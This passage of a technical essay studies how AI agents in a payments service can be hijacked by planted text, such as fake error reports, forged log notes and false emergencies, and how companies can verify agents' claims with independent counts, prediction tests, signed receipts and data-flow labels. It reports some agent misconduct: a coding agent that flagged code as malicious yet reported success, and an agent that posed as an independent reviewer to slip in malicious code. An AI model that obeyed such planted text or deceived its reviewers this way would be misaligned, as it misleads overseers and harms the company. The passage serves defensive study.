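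A similar weakness has affected working systems. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the firm Tenet Security sent fake error reports to Sentry, a crash-tracking service. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's reporting address, and coding agents received the fakes as trusted output. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed addresses, and that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. Sentry added a filter, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* points out that the agents still cannot tell a real crash from an invented one.

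Planted text can also hide a real incident. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a security analyst's assistant, assessing log entries from simulated attacks. When an entry contained a fake note from a security administrator calling it harmless, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. Text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict distorted 96% of its summaries. The experiment used one small model and artificial logs, but it suggests that an attacker who creates a fault in the database could also keep the security agent from noticing the theft and possibly objecting to the handover.

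### False errors inside a group of agents

A false error message can redirect a whole group of agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines systems in which a coordinator sends tasks to specialised agents, such as one that reads web pages and one that runs programs. A user asked for the contents of a page. The page contained a false error message that listed a further step as necessary for access, and that step led to running the attacker's program. The reading agent passed on the message, and the coordinator treated it as a trusted agent's report of an obstacle.

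The paper gives average success rates of 45% to 64% for this attack, depending on the system, though its figures for individual models average somewhat higher. Standard prompt injections almost never worked.

The group could do harm that its members would have refused to do. GPT-4o never ran the harmful program when the researchers asked it directly, but systems built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. The two Gemini models in the study never refused the direct request, so their results provide little evidence about this effect. In some runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the agent to run it.

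All the successful messages took the form of errors, in three different styles. No test used the same instructions without an error, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the error itself. The messages probably worked because coordinators have to respond to errors to be useful. When one agent reports that it is stuck, the coordinator looks for another that can get past the obstacle, and that agent often has more power.

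*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a false emergency that an agent spread but did not start. A researcher impersonated the agent's owner and told it that a named person was threatening him and others. The agent emailed its entire contact list and tried to post a warning on a social network for AI agents. The project's index of logs mentions more than 52 agents contacted, but the written account describes replies only from people, so it does not show that another agent acted on the alarm. Because the researcher used both a false identity and a false emergency, the case cannot separate their effects.

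### What created anomalies do to the odds

Of the company's 310 past claims, 300 were true and 10 were false, so a typical claim had a 0.968 chance of being true. Suppose attackers create 100 anomalies, each with one false claim. As before, a hostile agent's claim counts as false even if its diagnosis is correct.

The company now has 300 true claims and 110 false ones. The chance that a typical claimant is right falls to 300/410, or 0.732, below the 0.909 needed for a handover. An average handover used to gain the company about $32,000 and now loses it about $98,000, even though the honest agents are as good as before.

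The attackers harm the company whether or not it reacts. If it keeps handing over control, the 100 false claims cost it $50 million. If it stops, it gives up the $15 million it would have gained from the 300 true claims.

Even 0.732 is too high if the created anomalies come close together. Suppose the original claims arrived at a rate of ten a month and all 100 created anomalies fall in a single month. Then only about 9% of that month's claims are true. The company may not realise this in time, because it can count a claim as false only after investigating it.

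### An alarm that the claimant cannot write to

The company can refuse any handover until a measurement outside the claimant's control confirms the anomaly. It could use the banks' own counts of completed payments, or a small program that makes test payments and that none of the five agents can change. At 1,000 payments a minute, a one-minute count easily distinguishes 80 failures from the usual 5, so the check is fast enough to use during an incident. Whoever has the power to declare an emergency also needs an independent measurement of this kind.

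If the check confirms every genuine anomaly, the company can tolerate fewer than 20 of the 100 created ones passing, because handovers stop making money at 30 false claims for every 300 true ones. False telemetry, misread logs and exaggerated faults should mostly fail the check, but real faults caused on purpose will pass. If 15 of the 100 are real faults and the check catches the rest, the chance that a claimant is right rises back to 300/325, or 0.923. If attackers adapt and cause 25 real faults, that chance drops to 0.896 and handovers lose money again. Independent detection still helps, because causing a real fault usually takes more access and leaves more traces than inventing one.

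Some experimental evidence supports comparing several sources. *HunterAgent* (2026), which describes a system that reconstructs attacks from computer records, reports that forged network records lowered the system's precision by 8.7 percentage points. Comparison with other kinds of records reduced the damage. Such methods need at least one source that the attacker has not reached. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this as an assumption of its defence.

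Outsiders can sometimes influence data that the claimant can't. Anyone with a supply of invalid cards, for example, can raise the banks' count of failed payments. The company should also check where the failures come from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for a single source that produces most of the bad results, such as 90%. If one shop accounts for nearly all of the 75 extra failures, the company can block that shop's traffic without changing any agent's authority.

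### Keeping outsiders' text away from the agents

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence against the attack on repair agents. Before the agents start work, the company sends a harmless marker through every public form and address it can find, then searches its telemetry for the marker to learn which fields outsiders can fill. From then on, a program replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels before an agent reads them. A customer's name might become "User#12", and the label stays the same each time so that the agent can still follow one customer through the log.

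When the researchers repeated the attacks against this defence, none succeeded. The defence also had little effect on ordinary repairs. Across 12 tasks with three attempts each, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

Removing all outsider-supplied text is safer than labelling or filtering it, because nobody has to recognise which parts are dangerous. Pandey and Bhujang labelled the fields and told the model that their contents were untrusted data. This reduced the success rate of the false administrator's note from 68% to 15%, but text that imitated a final verdict still misled the model in 75% of summaries. Replacing suspicious phrases lowered that figure to 27%.

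*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes a similar division of cloud records into fields that the provider generates and fields that users supply. Its prototype groups events into sessions using only the provider's fields, but does not yet protect the language model from the users' text.

The defence can fail if the company overlooks a field, or if a log has no regular structure for the program to work with. An attacker can also use another route, such as a malicious tool. The defence does not cover telemetry that a compromised database agent writes itself. Outsiders can still set off the alert by sending failing requests, though they can no longer supply the explanation. The billing agent may need some of the removed text, since customers describe disputed charges in their own words.

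### When one agent finds both the fault and the cure

An agent that causes a fault can be the first to report it and offer a repair. Real experts are often first too, because the agent that monitors a database is the one most likely to notice a database fault and know how to repair it. A rule that refuses control to any agent that does both would therefore often exclude real experts.

Suppose the same agent found the fault and the cure in 240 of the 300 true claims, 9 of the 10 original false ones and 96 of the 100 created ones. Refusing all of these would leave 60 true claims and 5 false ones, so each remaining claim would have a 0.923 chance of being true. Handovers would be profitable again, but the company would turn away four-fifths of its real experts. If nobody were creating anomalies, the same rule would lose the company a net $7.5 million, giving up $12 million in gains to avoid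 $4.5 million in damage.

Such a rule could go badly wrong, as the fire in New Mexico shows. The crew that lit the fire also noticed the danger and asked for help, so the rule would have counted against a request that should have been approved quickly.

The company should treat the pattern as a reason to check what the claimant did before the fault. If the database agent changed a setting at 13:58 and payments began to fail at 14:00, the agent may be hostile, or it may have made an honest mistake and know how to undo it. In either case, the company can have another agent restore the old setting and see whether the failures stop, without giving the database agent new authority.

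Whoever checks a claim has to be independent of the agent that made it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent disguised the code as an ordinary bug fix and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change.

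An expert may also notice a fault before it affects any payments, while an independent count still shows 5 failures a minute. If the company ignored such early warnings, it would lose some of its most useful ones. It can respond to them by waking the engineer early or pausing a software release, since neither step requires a handover and a false warning would do little harm.

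## Testing during an incident whether a claimant knows what it says

If the banks' own counts confirm that about 80 payments a minute are failing, the anomaly is real, but the other four agents still don't know whether the database agent understands it. They need a test that takes only minutes and whose result they can judge without being database experts.

### What a novice can go by

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophy paper, asks how a novice can choose between two self-declared experts who contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise such as credentials, their interests and biases, and their past success. He was writing about people, and some of this evidence loses most of its value when the claimant is a language model and a decision is due in minutes.

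A novice often can't check an expert's premises or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests judging the debate instead, because an expert who rebuts every opposing point probably knows more than one who never does. He warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them too. A language model can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not its diagnosis is right, so the other agents can learn almost nothing from its fluency. They can still use the parts of an argument they can check. For example, if the database agent says that payments through every bank are failing equally, the network agent can verify that.

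Experts' arguments may also be more useful to people when they can be checked. In an experiment reported in *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?*, people who heard competing experts alone still made worse decisions on difficult problems than on easy ones. People decided significantly better when the experts exchanged reasons, faced a penalty for lying, or faced a threat of verification.

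Agreement from other agents supports a claim only if those agents would probably have noticed a mistake, which is doubtful if they share a model or have read the same log. Credentials and past results are available immediately, but they describe the agent before this incident and cannot show whether an outsider has since taken it over.

People's interests are often easy to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader can look up who paid for a study, but a hijacked database agent appears to have the same interests as it did before it was hijacked. The other agents can see that it is asking for a lot of power, but a real expert might ask for just as much.

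Goldman thinks past success may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, and his account of how novices can judge it suggests a faster test. Some statements that only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to see. Someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still tell when it is working again. The agents can use this test within a single incident by asking the claimant for a prediction at 14:04 and checking it at 14:06.

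### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Tests based on predictions are easier to cheat than they look. Suppose the database agent must state every minute the probability that more than 80 payments will fail in the next one, and the other agents check only whether its average forecast matches how often this happens. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a strategy that would let the agent pass whatever happens, even if it knew nothing about databases. The agent starts with 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever its forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. Its overestimates and underestimates always cancel to within half an event, so after 100 minutes its average forecast is within 0.5 percentage points of the actual frequency.

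A stricter calibration test groups forecasts by their stated probability and checks, for example, whether the event happened about 70% of the times the forecast was 70%. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that an ignorant forecaster can also pass this test by choosing some forecasts at random. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result to any test that ends after a fixed number of periods and passes forecasters who state the true probabilities.

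Olszewski and Sandroni extended it again, to tests that can continue indefinitely. Their theorem has three conditions. The test must rarely fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. Its result must depend only on what happened and the forecasts made along the way, not on what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. And the forecaster must know the test or, if the tester chooses one at random, the probability of each being chosen. If such a test passes true experts at least 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as he likes.

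Suppose a reading has 20 possible values, and a forecaster must name one that will not occur. A true expert names the least likely value, which has a probability of at most 1 in 20, so the expert passes at least 95% of the time. An ignorant forecaster who names a value at random also passes 95% of the time, whichever value occurs.

The general proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature, who chooses the events, possibly at random, and wins if the forecaster fails. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities passes the test at least 95% of the time, so a forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could pass that often, whatever the strategy was. By the minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference which side commits to a strategy first. The forecaster must therefore have a single random strategy that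 does about as well against everything Nature could do, and he can use it without knowing anything about the events.

The proof shows that this strategy exists, but finding it may take a great deal of computing power. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers.

### Ways around the theorem

The easiest condition for the payments company to drop is the promise to pass every true forecast. If an event might really have a 50% chance, the test has to pass a forecaster who says 50%, whichever outcome occurs, so an ignorant agent can pass by saying 50% too. The company can instead accept only forecasts of at least 95% or at most 5%, and fail the agent if the outcome it considered likelier doesn't occur. An expert who can honestly be that sure still passes at least 95% of the time, while an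 agent that guesses passes half the time. Olszewski and Sandroni confirm that their theorem doesn't cover cases where probabilities near 50% are impossible.

An expert who is still unsure would have to decline this test, which is acceptable before a handover. Databases suit definite predictions because a transaction either holds a given record or does not.

The tester can also use her own knowledge. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a tester who starts with suitable beliefs about the likely processes can usually tell informed experts from uninformed ones. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) permits only theories that a forecaster can learn from data, and requires the expert to name a date by which he will be ready to make a sharp prediction. In an incident, the database agent could promise at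 14:03 to make its prediction by 14:05.

Another option is to compare rival claimants. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a test can identify which one. Calibration alone is not enough for this comparison. If an event happens every second minute, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly says 0% or 100% each minute. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score instead, which by the formula given earlier is 0.75 for the first forecaster and 1 for the second.

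Comparisons have limits too. Foster and Vohra point out in their survey that both rivals can pass even if neither knows the truth. A forecaster who knows in advance what the rival will say can also cheat, because the comparison then becomes an ordinary test. The company should therefore collect each agent's prediction before that agent sees the others'.

*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2019) proposes a comparison between two experts that needs only one observation. Each expert receives the difference between its own Brier score and its rival's, plus a small bonus, for example 0.1. An expert who knows the true probability can always expect at least the bonus. If that probability is 10% or 90%, an ignorant agent that says 50% would lose an average of 0.06 against an informed rival, even with the bonus, so a cautious agent would decline to take part, but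 an overconfident one would not. Two ignorant agents would both collect the bonus if they gave the same forecast, which could easily happen if they run on the same model.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, treat expertise as knowing where to look, which fits an agent that can read records the others can't. They show that some payment offers can attract every real expert while deterring some ignorant claimants. Suppose a reading is equally likely to be high or low. The company pays an agent $3,500 to rule out one of the two, and charges it $8,000 if that one occurs. An agent that can't investigate expects to lose $500. An expert whose investigation reduces the chance of a mistake from 1/2 to 3/8 expects to gain $500, less the cost of investigating. But an ignorant agent convinced that one result has a 75% chance expects to gain $1,500 by ruling out the other,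 so it accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any offer acceptable to every expert will also attract ignorant agents with certain beliefs.

### How far an incident resembles the theory

A short incident makes it harder for the company to test a claimant. Foster and Vohra observe that a test with a single observation has to pass almost everyone if it must pass a forecaster who knows the truth. More time may not solve the problem. According to Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, an ignorant forecaster can avoid exposure for any given number of periods if the tester allows every possible theory.

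The company has an advantage over the testers in the theorems because it knows how databases work, can accept turning away some real experts, and can experiment on the service rather than only watch it. However, the theorems assume that the forecaster cannot influence events, and an agent inside the service may be able to.

### Four practical tests

Suppose the network agent suspects that the fault lies in the connection to one bank, and not in stalled transactions.

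The simplest test is to ask the claimant to predict a reading that nobody has taken. A prediction that payments will keep failing doesn't help, because both explanations imply it. The database agent could instead list five waiting payments that will fail because they need records held by stalled transactions. If 8% of payments are failing, an agent that picked five at random would get three or more right about 0.5% of the time. The other agents should exclude customers whose payments have just failed, since an agent with no diagnosis could copy those from the log. They should also take the reading from a source that the claimant can't alter.

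The agents can also ask what would prove the diagnosis wrong. A claimant can easily name something that hardly ever happens, as the case of the 20 possible readings shows, so a rival should propose the observation and the claimant should agree in advance that it would count. For example, a rival that blames the bank connection could predict that payments through other banks will succeed even when they need the records that the database agent listed. If those payments succeed, the database agent is wrong.

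Another agent can test the proposed cause in a copy of the system by stalling some transactions and sending test payments. If the payments fail with the same errors, the proposed cause can produce the fault, though something else may have caused it this time. If they don't, the proposed cause may still be right, because the copy may lack the heavy traffic that keeps the real fault going. The test is also likely to be slow unless the company already has a copy running.

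Finally, the other agents can try the repair on a small part of the service. Suppose the payments and their failures are spread evenly over 20 database servers. The agents pick one server at random, try the repair there and compare it with the other 19. Without this comparison, a fault that cleared up by itself would look like a successful repair. Goldman mentions the need for it in passing when he says that novices can see a treated system recover faster than untreated ones.

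One server handles 50 payments a minute. If the repair does nothing, about 4 payments will fail each minute, and if it works completely, usually none or one will. If the agents watch for one minute and allow at most one failure, a working repair passes 97% of the time and a useless one 8%. If they watch for two minutes and allow up to two failures, the figures are 99% and 1%.

A bad repair can pass even a trial with such low error rates. The claimant might stop the failures by switching off a fraud check, and the count of failed payments would not show this. Some repairs, such as restarting the whole service, can't be tried on one server at all.

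### How good the test has to be

With attackers creating anomalies, the company has 300 true claims and 110 false ones, so a typical claim has a 0.732 chance of being true. Suppose that real experts pass a test 90% of the time and false claimants 20%. Then 270 true claims and 22 false ones pass, and a claim that passes has a 0.925 chance of being true, which is above the 0.909 needed for a handover. If 30% of the false claimants pass, the chance is only 0.891, and the company should refuse. For a handover, at most 27 of the 110 false claims, or 24.5%, can pass the test.

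The test turns away 30 real experts, which costs the company $1.5 million in lost gains. But at a 20% pass rate it also stops 88 false claimants, which saves $44 million.

Each minute of testing uses up a fifteenth of the $50,000 that a quick repair is worth. If 20% of false claimants pass, a handover stops being worthwhile when the test takes longer than about 2.8 minutes. If only 5% pass, the test can take almost twelve minutes.

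The company could also combine two quick tests. If the tests' errors were independent, 81% of real experts and 4% of false claimants would pass both, and the chance that a passing claim is true would rise to 0.982. But errors are often related. For example, an agent that has misread the log may make two predictions that both come true for a reason it hasn't understood. The company should measure how often each group passes both tests, for instance by giving agents simulated outages along with wrong diagnoses to defend.

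### An attacker that knows the answer

An attacker that caused the fault can pass all four tests. It knows which payments will fail and how to reproduce the fault, and it can make a repair appear to work by stopping its own interference on the chosen server. In the theorems' terms, it is both the forecaster and Nature. It may pass more often than an honest expert, who passes 90% of the time.

Suppose, as before, that 15 of the 100 created anomalies are real faults, and that the agents that caused them always pass. The other false claimants still pass 20% of the time.

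| Situation | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker knows the cause | 270 | 22 | 0.925 |
| 15 attackers caused the fault themselves | 270 | 34 | 0.888 |
| The same, after the banks' counts have ruled out the 85 anomalies without a real fault | 270 | 17 | 0.941 |

The banks' counts and the test work better together, but neither stops an attacker that caused a fault and knows how it did so. If attackers caused 25 real faults, the chance in the last row would fall to 0.909, and handovers would only break even.

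A harder test could make matters worse. Suppose it passed 70% of real experts and only 5% of the false claimants that don't know the cause. The chance in the last row would drop from 0.941 to 0.931, because the test would turn away 60 more experts while the informed attackers still passed.

A claimant's knowledge is not evidence of its loyalty. Goldman defines an expert by true beliefs and the skill to use them, and treats the expert's interests as a separate matter. The company should also judge the database agent's interests separately from its knowledge, because a correct prediction shows that the agent understands the fault but doesn't show what it would do with control of production.

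A diagnosis specific enough to test, such as a list of twelve stalled transactions, may also be specific enough for another agent to act on. In that case, the database agent doesn't need control.

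## Evidence that can be checked without trusting the agent that presents it

Another agent can safely act on a list of twelve stalled transactions only if the list is accurate. If the database agent just writes the list in a message, the other agents have to trust it about twelve facts instead of the single claim that stalled transactions are holding the records. The company can require the database agent to provide the query that produced the list, the servers' responses, and signatures from a program that the database agent does not control.

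The records used to check an agent's evidence consist of provenance and attestations. Provenance is the record of where a piece of evidence came from and what anyone has done to it since. An attestation is a signed statement, by a component other than the agent making the claim, that a particular observation or computation took place.

### Who measures, who checks and who decides

Computer engineers face a similar problem with machines that report on their own condition. A bank's computer may reject a machine that is not in a known good state, but an infected machine could falsely report that it is healthy. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general design for remote attestation, a way to produce trustworthy reports of this kind. The document records a consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards, but it is informational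 and not a standard.

The design has three main roles. An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result. A relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to grant access. Within the attester, one part measures another and signs the evidence, and the measured part must be unable to tamper with the part that measures it.

In the payments service, the attester could be a database server together with a recorder, a small program that passes agents' queries to the server and signs its answers. A checking program is the verifier, and the program that grants handovers is the relying party. The database agent only delivers the signed records.

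Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the relying party to get its result. In the passport model, the attester collects a result from the verifier and shows it to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to the verifier. The background-check model suits an incident better because a result that the verifier issued an hour ago may no longer be true.

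Passing a check does not by itself determine whether a device or agent should be given access or authority. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company may not want every healthy laptop on its network. Similarly, a database agent with accurate records is not automatically entitled to control production systems.

### Hashes, signatures and one-time numbers

A hash is a short string that a program computes from data of any length. Changing a single character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same hash. A recorder can therefore store a 32-byte hash in place of a long answer, and anyone who has the answer can later confirm that it matches. If every record also contains the hash of the record before it, altering or removing a record causes a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one.

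The recorder can sign its records the way a publisher signs an agent card, with a secret key for signing and a public one for checking. Some systems use a single secret key for both. This is fast, but any agent that can check a record can also forge one.

A valid record can still be old. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to show that a record is recent. The signer can include the time from a trusted clock. It can instead include the latest identifier from a central service that sends everyone a new one at intervals. The third way is for the checker to generate an unpredictable one-time number, called a nonce, and ask the signer to include it. If the network agent generates a nonce at 14:04 and the signed answer contains it, the recorder signed the answer after 14:04. The recorder could still have measured the values earlier and saved them, so it also has to run the query after the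 nonce arrives.

### The evidence for twelve stalled transactions

Suppose the database agent queried all 20 database servers at 14:02 and found 12 transactions that had been idle for over a minute but were still locking records that other payments needed. A complete set of evidence would cover seven questions.

| Question | What the evidence contains |
|---|---|
| Which query ran? | The exact text of the query |
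| On which machines? | The names of the 20 servers, with a hash of each one's settings |
| When? | The time on the recorder's clock and the record's number in the chain |
| What came back? | The servers' full answers, which list the twelve transactions and the records they hold |
| Who signed it? | The recorder, with a key that no agent can read |
| How does the conclusion follow? | A comparison of held records with failed payments, which a program can repeat |
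| What is missing? | The numbers of all the other queries the agent has run since 14:00 |

The database agent can normally change the settings, and a changed setting could affect what a query returns. So the checking program compares each hash with the one the company stored when it last approved the settings.

The recorder should fill in this form, not the agent. Manivannan and Alharthi warn that a language model with ten fields to complete and evidence for only six will invent four values that sound as plausible as the rest.

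The twelve transactions might be harmless, so the claim that they are causing the failures still has to be checked. A program can look up which records were needed by each of the 80 payments that failed in the latest minute. Suppose 74 of them were waiting for a record that one of the twelve transactions held, and none of the 920 successful payments needed such a record. Then the transactions are almost certainly blocking the payments, though this does not explain why the transactions stalled.

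*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes a certificate for steps like this. The certificate ties each value in an agent's answer to particular records and to one operation from a fixed list, such as adding, sorting or merging. A program can then repeat the operation and compare the results. The agent does not decide which questions the certificate must answer. The payments company would have to add matching to the list of operations. The certificate would still establish only that the records support the answer, "not external truth".

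Omissions are harder to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) notes that a checker can confirm that an agent used a tool by looking at the events the agent cites, but must search every recorded call to confirm that the agent didn't use it. If the database agent ran nine queries and presented one, the checking program should fetch the other eight from the recorder. One of them might show that the twelve transactions stalled at 13:30, half an hour before the failures began, which the agent would need to explain.

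### Running the query again

At 14:04 the network agent sends the recorder the same query with a new one-time number. The recorder runs it on all 20 servers through a read-only account and returns signed answers that include the number. If the transactions are stalled, most of the twelve should still be there with the same starting times. A spare copy of the database usually wouldn't help, because it contains the stored data but not the list of which transactions hold which records.

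The network agent can compare two lists without understanding databases. But it shouldn't run just any query the claimant supplies, since a badly written one could slow the service further, and a dishonest one could return twelve rows whatever the state of the database. The company can avoid both problems by approving diagnostic queries in advance, with a plain description of what each result means.

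A matching answer confirms that the database agent reported the servers' data accurately. It adds little evidence that the data are correct, because both agents read the same source.

### Signed records of what agents do

Several systems already produce parts of this evidence. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a design in which the software that runs an agent's tools signs a receipt for every call, and a checker compares the agent's answer with the receipts. Basu tested it on 1,800 artificial answers, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the sound answers, and added 12 milliseconds per answer. Asking the model twice and comparing its answers caught only 45% of the errors and took three to five seconds.

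The design would need two changes for use in the payments service. It uses one secret key for both signing and checking receipts, so any agent that could check a receipt could also forge one. The paper's signature formula covers a hash of the tool's output, but not the separate fields for the number of results and the key facts, which the checker relies on. The recorder should sign those fields too.

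*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the recorder in a separate program between the agent and its tools, so the agent's own software never holds the key. When Maxwell altered 200 receipts, the system rejected them all. It did much worse at comparing receipts with what agents wrote. In 60 live runs, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims about completed actions but also flagged 13 of 34 sound ones. A company that relied on such a check would turn away many real experts, so the database agent should make its claim in a fixed form, such as a list of transaction numbers, that a program can compare exactly with the receipts.

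Both systems leave signing to whoever operates the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving a call sign the receipt instead. A receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 to check, excluding the time to send it to a public log, and occupies 467 bytes. The payments company owns both its agents and its databases, so it would gain less from this than a company that uses outside services. It would benefit if the banks signed their counts of completed payments, but Figuera concedes that no service yet issues such receipts.

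The companies that run large models provide less evidence that outsiders can check. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and Google's Vertex AI sign tool calls, but only the provider can check the signatures. OpenAI checks the format of calls and Amazon Bedrock logs them, but neither signs each call. Even a signature that anyone could check would prove only that the model requested a database query, not what the database returned.

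Records of tool calls also omit what happens inside an agent. A long-running agent condenses its history, saves notes and reloads them later. The database agent may have a note that stalled transactions caused an outage in March, with no sign that the explanation came from a customer's message. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) addresses this by recording every such transfer of information. The software around the model writes the records, because the model may misreport what it read. Each record contains hashes and trust labels for the inputs and outputs, the permission in force, and the hash of the previous record.

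Shah and Kathrotia tested their system on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. The full records exposed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms, while a log of tool calls exposed 16.7%. Writing a record typically took 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, and the average record was 524 bytes. The records were designed to capture the six kinds of fault planted, so coverage of real faults may well be lower. The system also assumes that nobody has tampered with the software around the model, and an attacker can still use unrecorded channels or flood the recorder with events.

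### Following untrusted text through the agents

The twelve transactions may be real even if planted text led the database agent to blame them. To find out where a diagnosis came from, the company must track how data moves through its agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as secret or public. Anything an agent derives from several inputs is untrusted if any of those inputs is untrusted. A program checks the labels before any important action. If the database agent has read a log containing customers' text, its message is labeled untrusted and cannot trigger a handover by itself.

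With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in its benchmark. With the rules switched off, its extra mechanisms made the agent 6.3% less useful than a basic design.

Even when each agent is protected separately, untrusted data can pass between agents as if it were trusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies connected agents that each use CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans using only trusted instructions and a second model, without tools, reads the untrusted data. When one agent included untrusted data in its request to another, the second agent treated the whole request as trusted. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. The last improvement is small on average, but a determined attacker would look for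 the gap it closes. In the payments service, the message of 14:03 should reach the other four agents as data to examine, never as an instruction.

Labels may also help a claim keep its meaning. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed unsupported claims through chains of five small models. At the end, 31% of the claims still meant the same when the models were all different, and 63% did when the same model was used throughout. Attaching the source, evidence and status to each claim raised the second figure to 97%. Some of that gain may come from the structured form the models had to fill in, which makes copying easier. The models also failed to preserve the full provenance 6% to 16% of the time at each step. If those failures were independent, about 60% of claims would keep it through all five steps, so a program should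 carry the provenance instead.

Under strict labels, a single line of customers' text makes everything derived from the log untrusted, even conclusions that did not depend on that line. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by examining which parts of its input a model drew on. The tool removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent and took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per model call. The company can set it to miss about 1% of real influences, but that rate holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used to calibrate the tool. Attackers can choose inputs that don't, so the company should keep the strict labels for handovers.

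*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which works after the event. It replaces suspect text with neutral text and tests whether the agent would still have acted the same way. This can reveal an influence even if none of the text appears in the action. Combined with other checks, the method found 93.5% of the influences in 400 test scenarios that the researchers built themselves, and it took about 0.25 seconds per step. The company could use it to work out whether the database agent was hijacked, misled or simply wrong.

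### False readings, omissions and old records

A recorder signs whatever data a tool returns, even if the data is wrong. If a fault in the servers' software lists finished transactions as still open, every signature on the evidence will be valid even though the twelve transactions are no longer open. Basu found that 1.3% of the claims his system rated "fully verified" were wrong, mainly because the tool had returned bad data. Running the query again would repeat the error. The company needs a different kind of measurement, such as a test payment that uses one of the records the transactions have supposedly locked. If the payment succeeds, the record is not locked and the list is wrong.

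Genuine records can also mislead if the claimant chooses which ones to present. Suppose each of 20 queries has a 5% chance of seeming to support a false diagnosis. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and the agent could present only that query without misreporting it. The checking program therefore needs the whole numbered list. Figuera points out that a log's operator could also withhold records, returning ten valid receipts when twenty exist. The company can guard against this by keeping copies of the log in two places under separate control. Even a complete log shows only the queries the agent ran, so it may still record a poor investigation.

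The database agent could also present records from a real outage last month. One-time numbers prevent this for new queries. For older records, *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking each part separately is not enough, because a valid citation and a valid log can come from different runs or support a different claim. The paper's receipts bind together the claim, the exact source passage, the version of the source and the steps that produced the claim, so that nobody can reuse one part elsewhere unnoticed.

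### Forged records and wrong conclusions

If an attacker obtains the recorder's key, forged records pass every check. The key should be on a machine where the database agent has no account. The company can also require a second signature from the database server, so that an attacker needs two keys.

Once the company discovers that its key was stolen, it has to decide which earlier records to trust. It can't rely on the dates written on them, because a thief can put any date on a forgery. Figuera instead uses the time at which an independent log received each record. Records logged before the company cancelled the key remain valid, including any forgeries. In an incident that lasts fifteen minutes, the company will probably not discover the theft in time to cancel the key before forgeries are logged.

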